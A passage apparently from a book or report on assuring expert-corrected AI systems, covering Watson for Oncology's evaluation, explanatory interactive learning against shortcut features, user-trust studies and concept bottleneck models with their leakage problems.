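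Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, tested how well that experience applied in the Netherlands. They invented 190 colon cancer cases, systematically varying the facts that could change the decision about chemotherapy after surgery. In 69 of them (36 per cent), Watson recommended chemotherapy when the Dutch guideline did not. There were no such cases under the US guideline. Most of Watson's apparent errors therefore reflected differences between the two countries' standards. Because rare and common combinations of facts counted equally, the 36 per cent does not estimate the share of Dutch patients who would be affected.

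This one narrow decision took 190 test cases, whereas IBM had trained Watson on all of ovarian cancer with 106.

Watson's advice suited some hospitals better than others, and guidelines were only part of the reason. A Danish hospital decided not to buy the system after its doctors agreed with Watson in about 33 per cent of cases, and one of its directors complained that IBM gave too much weight to American studies. In South Korea, researchers found that national insurance didn't cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. A Taiwanese hospital followed American guidelines but often gave lower doses to limit side effects. Agreement was higher at a hospital in Shanghai, where *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91 per cent concordance for 250 patients.

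IBM responded by letting hospitals adapt the program. At Bumrungrad, where oncologists use Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, the manager of the Watson programme said doctors saw little point in being told what they had just taught it. He thought the adapted version was far more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no oncologists, where doctors followed its advice nearly 100 per cent of the time. Patients there may have fared much better than they would have under generalists without help. But that figure measures only how often doctors followed the advice, and nobody at the hospital could tell whether advice adapted for Bangkok suited patients in Ulaanbaatar.

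### Which faults came from the experts

Watson relied on one or two doctors for each cancer, so its advice reflected their preferences, which sometimes departed from national guidelines, according to the slides. Real records from the same hospital would have carried much of the same bias, because its doctors had chosen those treatments too. Norden proposed basing the advice on standard guidelines, adapting it to each location and marking where Memorial Sloan Kettering differed, which would have shown users whose opinion they were getting.

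Teaching Watson through cases also made its knowledge hard to update. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that one conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, but that Watson needed new literature and new cases before it could change its advice. Experts could not correct a preference expressed through hundreds of cases by changing a single rule, as they could in MYCIN.

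Other weaknesses had little to do with expert knowledge. Chin's team in Houston spent many hours trying to get Watson to read the abbreviations and errors in medical records. MD Anderson spent more than $60 million before it shelved the project. In Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into Watson for Oncology.

Watson's explanations were also faulty. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, found that it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them. The recommendation came from Watson's training and the study from a separate literature search, so Kang could not learn from the study why Watson had chosen the drug.

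IBM's marketing then hid where the advice came from. In 2018, a senior vice president said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results." A doctor at the Florida hospital told patients that it was like "a worldwide consultation". If IBM had been honest about the source, he could have told them that the advice reflected the views of a few specialists in New York.

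### What an assurance case would have needed

An assurance case for Watson would have had to begin with a narrower claim than "Watson helps treat cancer". The claim would specify the cancers, the hospitals and the kind of doctor using the advice, and exclude the rare tumours missing from Watson's training. Invented patient cases would be useful evidence for part of this claim. Testers could combine each drug with each condition that rules it out, as Keikes and colleagues did with the Dutch guideline, and check whether Watson still recommended the drug. Different people should write the tests and the training cases, or both sets may omit the same kinds of patient.

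Measuring how often the advice was unacceptable in practice would still require real patients' cases, and a blinded panel would need to review all the treatment choices, including those on which Watson and the doctors agreed. Two people should enter the same records separately. Coiera points out that the Indian study never checked whether its two data-entry doctors would have coded a case the same way. IBM also issued 11 software releases in one year. Levitan said the company tested every version, and the assurance case would have needed the results of those tests.

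The largest gap in the evidence for Watson concerned patients' health. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018, according to a summary on Slashdot, that no published research showed Watson improving outcomes. IBM's closest evidence was a study of 1,000 Indian patients, presented in 2019, in which a tumour board changed 13.6 per cent of its decisions after seeing Watson's advice, most often because of evidence for newer treatments. The study shows that Watson influenced experts, which concordance cannot show, but not whether the patients did better.

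Finding out would have taken a large trial. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients normally survive for a given period, and that each changed decision raises that patient's chance of surviving by 10 percentage points. If 13.6 per cent of decisions change, the survival rate rises by only 1.36 points. A trial would need about 17,500 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of significance. Among the New Jersey non-specialists, about 39 per cent of decisions changed. At that rate, about 2,100 patients per group would be enough, so a trial would have been most practical in the hospitals that IBM was keenest to help.

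Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial before IBM sold the product. Norden warned in a June 2017 presentation that a rigorous study at that stage "could be embarrassing at best", because hospitals around the world were already using the product.

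## Correcting the reasons an image classifier gives: explanatory interactive learning

*Explanatory interactive learning* lets an expert correct a model's explanations, which are computed from the model itself rather than taken from a separate literature search, as Watson's were. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, where the explanation is usually a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer.

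The model classifies a picture and shows its heat map, and the expert checks both. If the answer is wrong, the expert supplies the right one, as in ordinary training. Sometimes the answer is right but the heat map highlights something irrelevant, such as a website's watermark on pictures of horses. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe this as being right for the wrong reasons. Another "horse" label would not help much, since the model already gives that answer, so the expert marks the watermark as irrelevant and the developers retrain the model not to use it.

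### A penalty on forbidden pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the expert's marks into the training objective. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Let A_nd be 1 if the expert has marked pixel d of picture n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Let ŷ_nk be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let y_nk be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises

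L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalises large gradients at the marked pixels, and the third discourages large weights θ. The developers choose λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of the two penalties.

A model with two features shows the effect. Let x1 be 1 if a leaf has spots and −1 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the background is dark and −1 if it is pale. In the training pictures, every diseased leaf has spots and a dark background, and every healthy leaf has neither. The model computes z = w1x1 + w2x2 and gives disease a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

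Since x1 and x2 are always equal in training, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. Weights of 1 and 2 fit as well as weights of 3 and 0, and both pairs give the correct answer a probability of 95 per cent. For a spotted leaf on a pale background, however, the first pair gives a 27 per cent probability of disease and the second gives 95 per cent.

Suppose the expert marks the background as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient in the penalty is (1 − 2p)w2. Weights of 1 and 2 give a penalty of about 3.3λ₁ per picture, while weights of 3 and 0 give none. The ordinary error is the same for both, so, leaving aside the third term, training now favours the model that uses only the spots.

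Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, which is what the same network achieves on plain digits. On an artificial problem with coloured pixels, marking all but the relevant pixels as irrelevant reduced the number of examples needed for 95 per cent accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. Those marks revealed much of the answer, but the result shows how much data a correct statement can replace.

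Developers normally choose settings like λ₁ by measuring accuracy on pictures held back from training, but here those pictures contain the same misleading squares, so a model that uses the squares will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary error.

### Turning a correction into new pictures

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data and leaves the objective alone. For each area that the expert marks, it adds copies of the picture with the same label but different content in that area, such as random pixels. In the leaf example, it could add a spotted leaf on a pale background, labelled "diseased". The model with weights of 1 and 2 would get that picture wrong, so training on it would tend to change those weights.

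CAIPI works with any kind of model, including those without gradients. It gets its explanations from LIME, a tool that alters an input in many ways and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the model's output.

On pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading squares, a network trained without corrections scored 48 per cent on the test. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the score to 82 per cent, and adding three raised it to about 85 per cent, roughly the same as with the gradient penalty. A program supplied the corrections in place of a person, and all of them were right and complete.

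On the coloured-pixel problem, the effect of corrections also depended on the kind of model. They had little effect on one version of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, but a clear effect on another version that favours rules using only a few features. An expert's correction may therefore achieve little if the model is poorly suited to representing it.

### Sugar-beet leaves and the jelly underneath them

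*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known trial with real scientific data, on Cercospora leaf spot, a serious disease of sugar beet. The team cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed each disc daily for up to five days. This gave 504 pictures of healthy tissue and 1,906 of infected tissue. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The camera recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range, and the team also made ordinary colour versions of the pictures.

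A network trained on the full range of wavelengths had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 99 per cent, which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. The heat maps for infected samples highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The team then found that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones.

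A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team applied her decision to all the pictures by marking everything outside the leaf, so she did not have to correct them one at a time. They then retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on a late layer. Afterwards the heat maps highlighted the leaf, and often the spots. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

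| Test pictures | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Background replaced by the average background colour | 81 | 87 |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole pictures | 50 | 82 |

The correction appears to have made the network worse on the original pictures, as we should expect when a network can no longer use a clue that works only in that laboratory. The corrected network did better on the altered pictures, by 6 or 32 points depending on how the researchers replaced the background.

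The figures also raise doubts about the heat maps. The uncorrected network still scored 81 per cent when every picture had the same background, so it must have relied a good deal on the leaf. If the corrected network ignored the background, it should have scored 95 per cent on all three tests, but it lost 8 points on one altered set and 13 on the other. This may be because values in a late layer can combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, so a point over the leaf may still carry information about the agar.

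The correction failed on the ordinary colour pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 and could not get the network to ignore the background completely. Its accuracy fell only from 89 to 87 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

Because the biologist's rule was the same for every picture, the team could also have blanked out the background before classification, in training and in use. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because experts' marks may be imprecise. Blanking also requires software that can find the leaf in every new picture. But blanking is easier to defend in an assurance case, because an engineer can confirm without interpreting the network that the agar's colour never reaches it.

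### When only the explanation changes

The penalty acts on an explanation, so training can reduce it by changing the explanation without changing the behaviour. For example, a model of the leaves could ignore the spots entirely and compute z = 3 tanh(5x2). This curve is steep near zero but almost flat at 1 and −1, the only values x2 takes in training, so the penalty on each picture is about 0.000006λ₁, compared with 7.4λ₁ for the simpler model z = 3x2. Both models give practically the same answers and depend completely on the background.

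The gradient is correct in each case, but it describes only the effect of a slight change to the input. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be close to zero for inputs far from the boundary between classes. CAIPI would catch this model by producing an image of a diseased leaf on a pale background.

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six correction methods and checked the results with three kinds of heat map, namely input gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is based on a late layer of the network, like the heat maps in the sugar-beet study. Their "wrong reason" score is the percentage of the forbidden area that a heat map highlights. The table shows test accuracy and these scores, in per cent, for three of the methods on digits with misleading squares and on photographs of skin lesions.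 Some of the training photographs had coloured patches beside the lesion.

| Pictures | Correction | Accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits | Penalty on gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits | Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Digits | Altered copies | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
| Skin lesions | None | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
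| Skin lesions | Penalty on gradients | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Skin lesions | Penalty on Grad-CAM | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Skin lesions | Altered copies | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

Each penalty did best on the kind of heat map it had trained the network to improve. After training with the gradient penalty, an expert who checked the digits with gradients would conclude that the network no longer used the squares, while one who used LIME would still see a third of the forbidden area highlighted. Accuracy supports the first expert in this case. The squares had random shades in the test, and the corrected network was as accurate as one trained on digits without squares.

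The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. Most of the heat maps improved, some greatly, but none of the six methods raised accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues regard the better heat maps as evidence that the corrections were useful. But they had removed pictures with patches from the test set, so the test could not show whether a patch still changed the answer. A network that classifies lesions well but answers "benign" whenever it sees a patch would pass this test with or without a correction. A better test would include pictures of malignant lesions with patches pasted onto them.

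As a control, the comparison also tested marks on parts of the picture with neither a digit nor a square. Such marks contain no useful knowledge and should make no difference. With one method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation, they raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points from correct marks. The expert's knowledge therefore contributed very little to the gain. With another method, the useless marks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points.

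On the digits, marks that covered only the top half of each square worked nearly as well as complete marks for most methods. CAIPI was an exception. It gained 6.7 points with the incomplete marks, compared with 20.0 with complete ones, because its altered copies still contained half of the square.

Explanations can also be unstable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which explanation methods gave opposite scores to the same feature in two inputs that a person could not tell apart. It argues that penalties based on such scores train the model on an unreliable signal. Experts can sometimes improve the explanations themselves. In *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) used expert knowledge to generate more realistic altered inputs for explaining models of Covid-19 incidence and ship movements.

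### Whether telling requires an explanation

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, says that developers have to be aware of a shortcut before they can remove it. An explanation from the system, such as a heat map or the explanations MYCIN gave Davis, is only one way of finding out. The digit network's drop from 99.6 to 55 per cent would have alerted its developers to a problem even if they had never seen an explanation.

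An expert may also know before training starts what is irrelevant. In most of these experiments, the researchers marked the squares from the beginning because they had put them there. Ross and colleagues also have a method that needs no marks. They train a network, then train another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert can then choose among the networks. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. The expert here needs explanations to choose a network, but not to say what should change.

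In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2025), Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy at the University of Edinburgh tested the value of explanations more directly. They built a program that learns to recognise types of toy truck through simulated conversations with a teacher. The program stores rules and example images, so a correction takes effect without retraining a large network.

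The researchers compared three ways of teaching. In the first, the teacher only corrected the program's answers. In the second, the teacher also stated rules such as "dump trucks have dumpers". In the third, the program could also explain a mistake by pointing to a part of the truck and naming it, and the teacher could reply that this part was not a dumper. They counted mistakes over 120 trucks and averaged the counts across 30 runs.

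When there were four types of truck and the program was poor at recognising parts, telling it rules reduced its mistakes, and adding explanations reduced them further. The harder task had five types, some of which shared parts. With the same poor recognition of parts, rules alone led to more mistakes than simply correcting the program's answers. Rules with explanations led to only slightly fewer mistakes than correcting the answers.

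Explanations helped because they showed the teacher which kind of correction the program needed. A program that mistakes a ladder for a dumper will misapply a correct rule about dumpers, and repeating the rule will not help. When the program started out good at recognising parts, rules with explanations had a smaller advantage over rules without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

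The study measured efficiency by the number of trucks, but the conversations with explanations could include more corrections per truck, so the study does not show that explanations save the teacher time. The program also assumed that every rule the teacher gave was true.

Heat maps are much less precise than these conversations. A person marking a picture can exclude an area, but cannot tell the model to use a spot's shape and ignore its colour. Models that predict named concepts, such as wing colour, let people make that kind of correction.

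### What giving feedback does to trust

Explanations can change users' opinions of a system even when its answers stay the same. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI that learned to classify small black-and-white patterns. Its accuracy rose to 100 per cent for everyone, but some participants saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, others saw ones that settled on a wrong rule, and the rest saw none. Those who saw wrong explanations trusted the AI less than the other two groups did, which was reasonable because a wrong rule may fail on new patterns. Correct explanations did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanations. However, the participants only watched and did not correct anything.

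In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 participants pictures in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. One group fixed wrong boxes and was told that the system would learn from the corrections. The other group only said whether the boxes were right. The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes in advance, with 18 mistakes in 90 pictures.

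The people who fixed boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a mistake better when they have fixed it.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They state in the summary that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. But in the new face experiment, with 107 participants, the reported tests showed no significant effect on trust, and the effect on perceived accuracy just missed significance. The people who fixed boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Part of the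 data came from the 2020 study, so the follow-up was not an independent replication.

Two more experiments in the follow-up came closer to explanatory interactive learning. Participants checked whether a program had correctly classified passages from history and computer science textbooks, and some could change the five words the program displayed as its reasons. Among 144 online workers and 94 students, correcting the reasons had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

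Participants in these text experiments also thought the program had become more accurate over the three rounds, although it was right 80 per cent of the time throughout. Even people who had no reason to think it was learning thought so. An expert's impression that corrections are improving a model is therefore poor evidence that they are.

### Testing whether a correction worked

The most direct test changes only the forbidden part of the input. For the sugar beet, a tester could place each leaf on agar from a sample of the other class and count how often the classifier's answer changes. If the answer changed for none of 299 independent leaves, the tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence that such a swap changes fewer than 1 per cent of answers.

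Cutting and pasting might itself change the network's answers, so the tester should also move leaves onto agar from other samples of the same class. If the answers change just as often, the agar's colour is probably not the cause. These tests need few new leaves, which is useful when data are sparse. But an answer that doesn't depend on the agar can still be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires new pictures from the places where farmers would use the system.

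To find out whether the expert's knowledge caused an improvement, developers can retrain the model with useless marks, as in the comparison of six methods. If they also use heat maps as evidence, they should choose a kind that played no part in training. Schramowski and colleagues set the strength of their penalty by looking at the heat maps, so the improvement in those heat maps is not independent evidence.

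The corrected model is a new configuration, so it also needs the tests the original passed. One of the six methods lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 88.4 to 80.3 per cent. Removing one shortcut may also leave the model using another. When Friedrich and colleagues corrected the network's use of coloured patches, the new heat maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which nobody had marked.

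## Correcting one concept at the moment of prediction: concept bottleneck models

A heat map can show that a network relied on a bird's wing, but not whether it classified the wing as red or brown. A *concept bottleneck model* displays that intermediate judgement and lets an operator change it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to build one from two parts. The first part uses the picture to predict *concepts*, which are human-named features such as "bone spur" or "wing colour". The second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. An operator can overwrite a predicted concept, which researchers call an *intervention*, and the second part then recalculates the answer immediately, without retraining.

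People contribute knowledge to a concept bottleneck model at two stages. Before training, they choose the concepts and usually label each one in every training picture, which is a lot of work when there are a hundred concepts. When the model is in use, they correct the concepts it gets wrong. A correction normally affects only the current case, whereas the rule that Davis added to MYCIN applied to every later patient.

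### How one correction changes the answer

Suppose that a model looks for severe arthritis in knee X-rays using three concepts, each with a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Its second part computes a weighted sum:

z = 2 × (bone spur) + 3 × (narrow joint space) + 1 × (calcification) − 3.5

The probability of severe arthritis is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For one patient, the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so z is −0.8, the probability is 31 per cent, and the model predicts "not severe".

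A radiologist sees that the joint space is clearly narrow and changes 0.2 to 1. Now z is 1.6, the probability is 83 per cent, and the answer is "severe". She did not have to know the weights or judge the severity herself. If she had misread the X-ray, her mistake would have changed the answer just as easily.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis. The model predicted ten concepts and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its root mean square error on the grade was just over 0.4. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values, using the same two for every X-ray, the error fell to about 0.3.

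Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the true values reveal much of the answer. The method works best in cases like this, where experts already reason from an agreed list of features.

The second experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes/no attributes. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all those describing wing colour, and chose the groups in random order. Errors fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The test also favoured the method, because they had used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes. A correction therefore supplied what was typical of the species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

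A program, rather than a person, made all of these corrections by looking up the true values. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that real experts would make mistakes. In one version of the knee model, which they had trained with little emphasis on predicting the concepts accurately, correcting concepts to their true values slightly increased the error.

### Which concept to check

An operator who has time to check only one concept should choose one that is both uncertain and important. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used a rule that combines the two. If q is the predicted probability that a concept is present, and all concepts take equal effort to check, the value of checking it is

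q(1 − q) × |P(answer if present) − P(answer if absent)|

For the knee, this gives 0.10 for the joint space, 0.05 for calcification and 0.03 for the bone spur. The model is least certain about calcification, but the joint space has a much larger effect on the answer.

Skirzyński and colleagues tried the rule on Sudoku boards with barely legible handwriting. Each of the 27 concepts was whether a particular row, column or block contained all nine digits. The model decided a board only when it was confident enough to be right 99 per cent of the time, and it decided 58.8 per cent of boards. That share rose to 70.6 per cent when a simulated person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board. After subtracting the effort of checking, the model saved 66.6 per cent of the work. With every concept checked, it decided 88.5 per cent of boards but saved no more work than with up to three checked.

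When the list of concepts is long, choosing well which ones to correct can matter a great deal. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier selection method that needed 12 corrections on average to halve the error, compared with 43 in random order. One correction can also provide information about other concepts, since a bird with a hooked beak probably has talons too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model of how concepts occur together, which uses each correction to update the rest. It outperformed two other designs on three datasets, whether concepts were chosen at random, by uncertainty, or by how much information each was likely to add.

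### Corrections that last, and language models

Correcting the same mistake on every new picture is tedious. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores mistakes and their corrections. When a new picture resembles an earlier mistake, the system can warn the operator or apply the old correction automatically. But a wrong correction can then spread to later cases, and each addition to the memory creates a new configuration of the system. An assessor would have to test how the system decides that two pictures are alike.

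Researchers have also brought concepts into language models. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, convert a model's internal numbers into scores for named concepts and back, so that the rest of the model can continue as before. Their trial interface let users adjust the scores, for example to reduce a bias. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), an unmodified language model makes the final prediction from the named concepts, and users can correct, remove or add concepts. This is more flexible than a weighted sum, but nobody can list every concept a user might add.

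A stricter design keeps the questions fixed. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software already does this. A language model answers the same questions about each situation, and a written rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

### Hidden information in the scores

Correcting a concept can make a prediction worse because the concept's score may carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose that, among patients with no calcification, the first part of the knee model gives mild cases a calcification score of 0.2 and severe ones 0.4. Both scores mean "probably absent", but the second part can learn to use the difference. If a radiologist then correctly enters 0, she erases the information that separated the two groups. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*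 (2025) gives an example where the score for "young" also carries the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the damage using photographs of birds and skin lesions. They compared models trained on concept labels from people with models trained on labels from software that matches pictures to words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

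| Pictures | Source of concept labels | No corrections | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 25 species | People | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| Birds, 25 species | Software | 84.8 | 44.5 |
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions | Software | 69.7 | 68.8 |

The bird figures come from a single training run, but a drop of 40 points is too large to dismiss. Making up to ten corrections per bird changed either model's accuracy by only a few points, so a brief trial could have missed the problem.

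Skirzyński and colleagues found the cause in another test. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, which differ in their body parts, and again trained a model on concept labels from software. Replacing the model's concept scores with true values lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points on the robots they selected for correction. They then replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. The rounded answers added no information, yet accuracy still fell by 11.3 points, so most of the loss came from erasing the exact scores.

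Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model cannot reliably identify reptiles from its concepts if "scales" is not among them. One experiment with the robots supports his premise. In it, 40 per cent of the test robots had a type of foot missing from the concept list. Even after every listed concept was corrected, a standard concept bottleneck model classified only 77 per cent of those robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others.

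Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to do well when an operator has corrected all the concepts, but operators usually correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested such training on bird data, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and a model with an extra channel for unnamed information. They applied accurate corrections one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error at some stage was higher than with no corrections. A new training penalty on harmful corrections reduced this share to 51.4 per cent.

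The increases in error were small, and the penalty reduced the worst of them by a further 93 per cent on average. But these are averages over many pictures, so a correction could still do serious harm in an individual case.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

A model can predict a concept accurately for the wrong reason. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of bird photographs with black patches and measured how far each concept's score moved on the scale from 0 to 1. Covering the relevant part moved the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered.

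The model could do this because it inferred the colour from the head or body. This was easy because the training labels gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises a crow by its head can label its tail correctly without using the tail. On photographs of everyday objects, where the labels describe each picture separately, the gap was wider, at 0.144 against 0.095.

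An operator can still overwrite a concept that the model has predicted from the wrong part of the image, but it is hard to know when to do so. If a branch hides the bird's head, the scores for its wings, tail and beak may all be wrong at once, and correcting one may not be enough. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions less dependent on irrelevant features. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents a design that derives each concept from the relevant region.

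### Operators who make mistakes

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested corrections made by real people instead of perfect ones. The team included Braines and Preece, who had worked on HAKF. In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Seven participants made a total of 93 changes to concepts, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The participants who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6 per cent of lesions correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who changed none.

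In the second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Of the 52 who could change its concepts, 23 did so. Their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the other players. In both studies, people's changes mostly made the concepts more accurate or left their accuracy about the same, but the model's final answers usually did not improve. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had trained on the wrong style of aces and sevens so that it would have more mistakes to correct.

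These studies are too small to rule out a useful effect, and participants chose whether to make changes. Many participants were also experimenting, and about half of the dermatologists' changes were exploratory. Such changes can help a person understand a model without improving its answer.

Even a good operator can do harm by correcting too many concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about four of 112 concepts wrong (3.4 per cent). An operator who is right 95 per cent of the time and overwrites all 112 would leave between five and six errors on average. Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated expert who was right about each robot concept 80 per cent of the time. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 per cent, but correcting all of them raised it only to 86.0 per cent.

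The effect of corrections also depends on which concepts the operator gets wrong. A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was right about the robots' concepts as often as the simulated expert, but its corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its answers about whether a robot had knees were no better than guesses, and that concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the two operators' answers about knees, the effects of their corrections on accuracy were swapped too.

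Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to ask a person only when it predicted that the person was more likely than the model to be right. In bird identification, with human answers that reflected annotators' recorded uncertainty, asking about concepts gave no advantage over asking only for the species. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that models that gain more from correct interventions also lose more from incorrect ones, so making a model more responsive to corrections does not solve the problem either.

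### Testing the corrections in advance

These models are attractive for assurance mainly because an operator can give only a limited number of instructions. For each yes/no concept, the operator can leave the score alone, set it to yes or set it to no, which makes 27 possible instructions for three concepts and 59,049 for ten. A computer can try every instruction on every test picture, because only the small second part of the model has to run again. With 112 concepts there are far too many instructions to try, but a limit of three corrections per picture reduces the number to about 1.8 million.

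A weighted sum makes the job even easier, because an engineer can calculate the largest possible effect of a correction from the weights, without testing any pictures. In the knee example, changing the calcification score can move z by at most 1, so it can never reverse an answer when z is above 1 or below −1. Nobody can set a comparable limit in advance on what a new rule might do in MYCIN or HAKF.

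The tests should include false corrections, since operators will make some. Verghese and colleagues tested only true ones. They could check all 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts when there were five concepts, but 50 concepts have more than a quadrillion combinations, of which their 512 random orders of correction covered at most about 25,000.

All this depends on each concept score measuring the concept it is named after. If the model has an extra channel for unnamed information, two pictures with the same concept values can get different answers, and a list of those values omits something that affects the result. Rounding the scores to yes or no, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, is an easy check for leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after correction always indicate leakage, but good results do not rule it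 out.

Developers can reduce the risk by training the second part on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use hidden differences in the scores. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, this method gave an error rate of 24.0 per cent before any corrections, compared with 19.9 per cent when they trained both parts together and 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The method also leaves the first part untested. The concepts could still be reasoning shortcuts, like the "red light" that stood for a pedestrian, so each one needs its own tests.

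Where the concepts pass, testers can simulate an operator's mistakes, such as the remote agent's false "No" in Austin. If a driving system had a "stop arm out" concept, testers could enter the same false answer for every recorded school bus and count how often the car would have driven on.

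## Changing a fact inside a language model: knowledge editing

*Knowledge editing* means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. For example, if a company replaces its chief executive after a large language model is trained, the model will go on giving the old name, and an operator may want to edit it to give the new one. An operator can overwrite a score in a concept bottleneck model because the score has a name, but a language model has no labels showing which weights are responsible for a fact.

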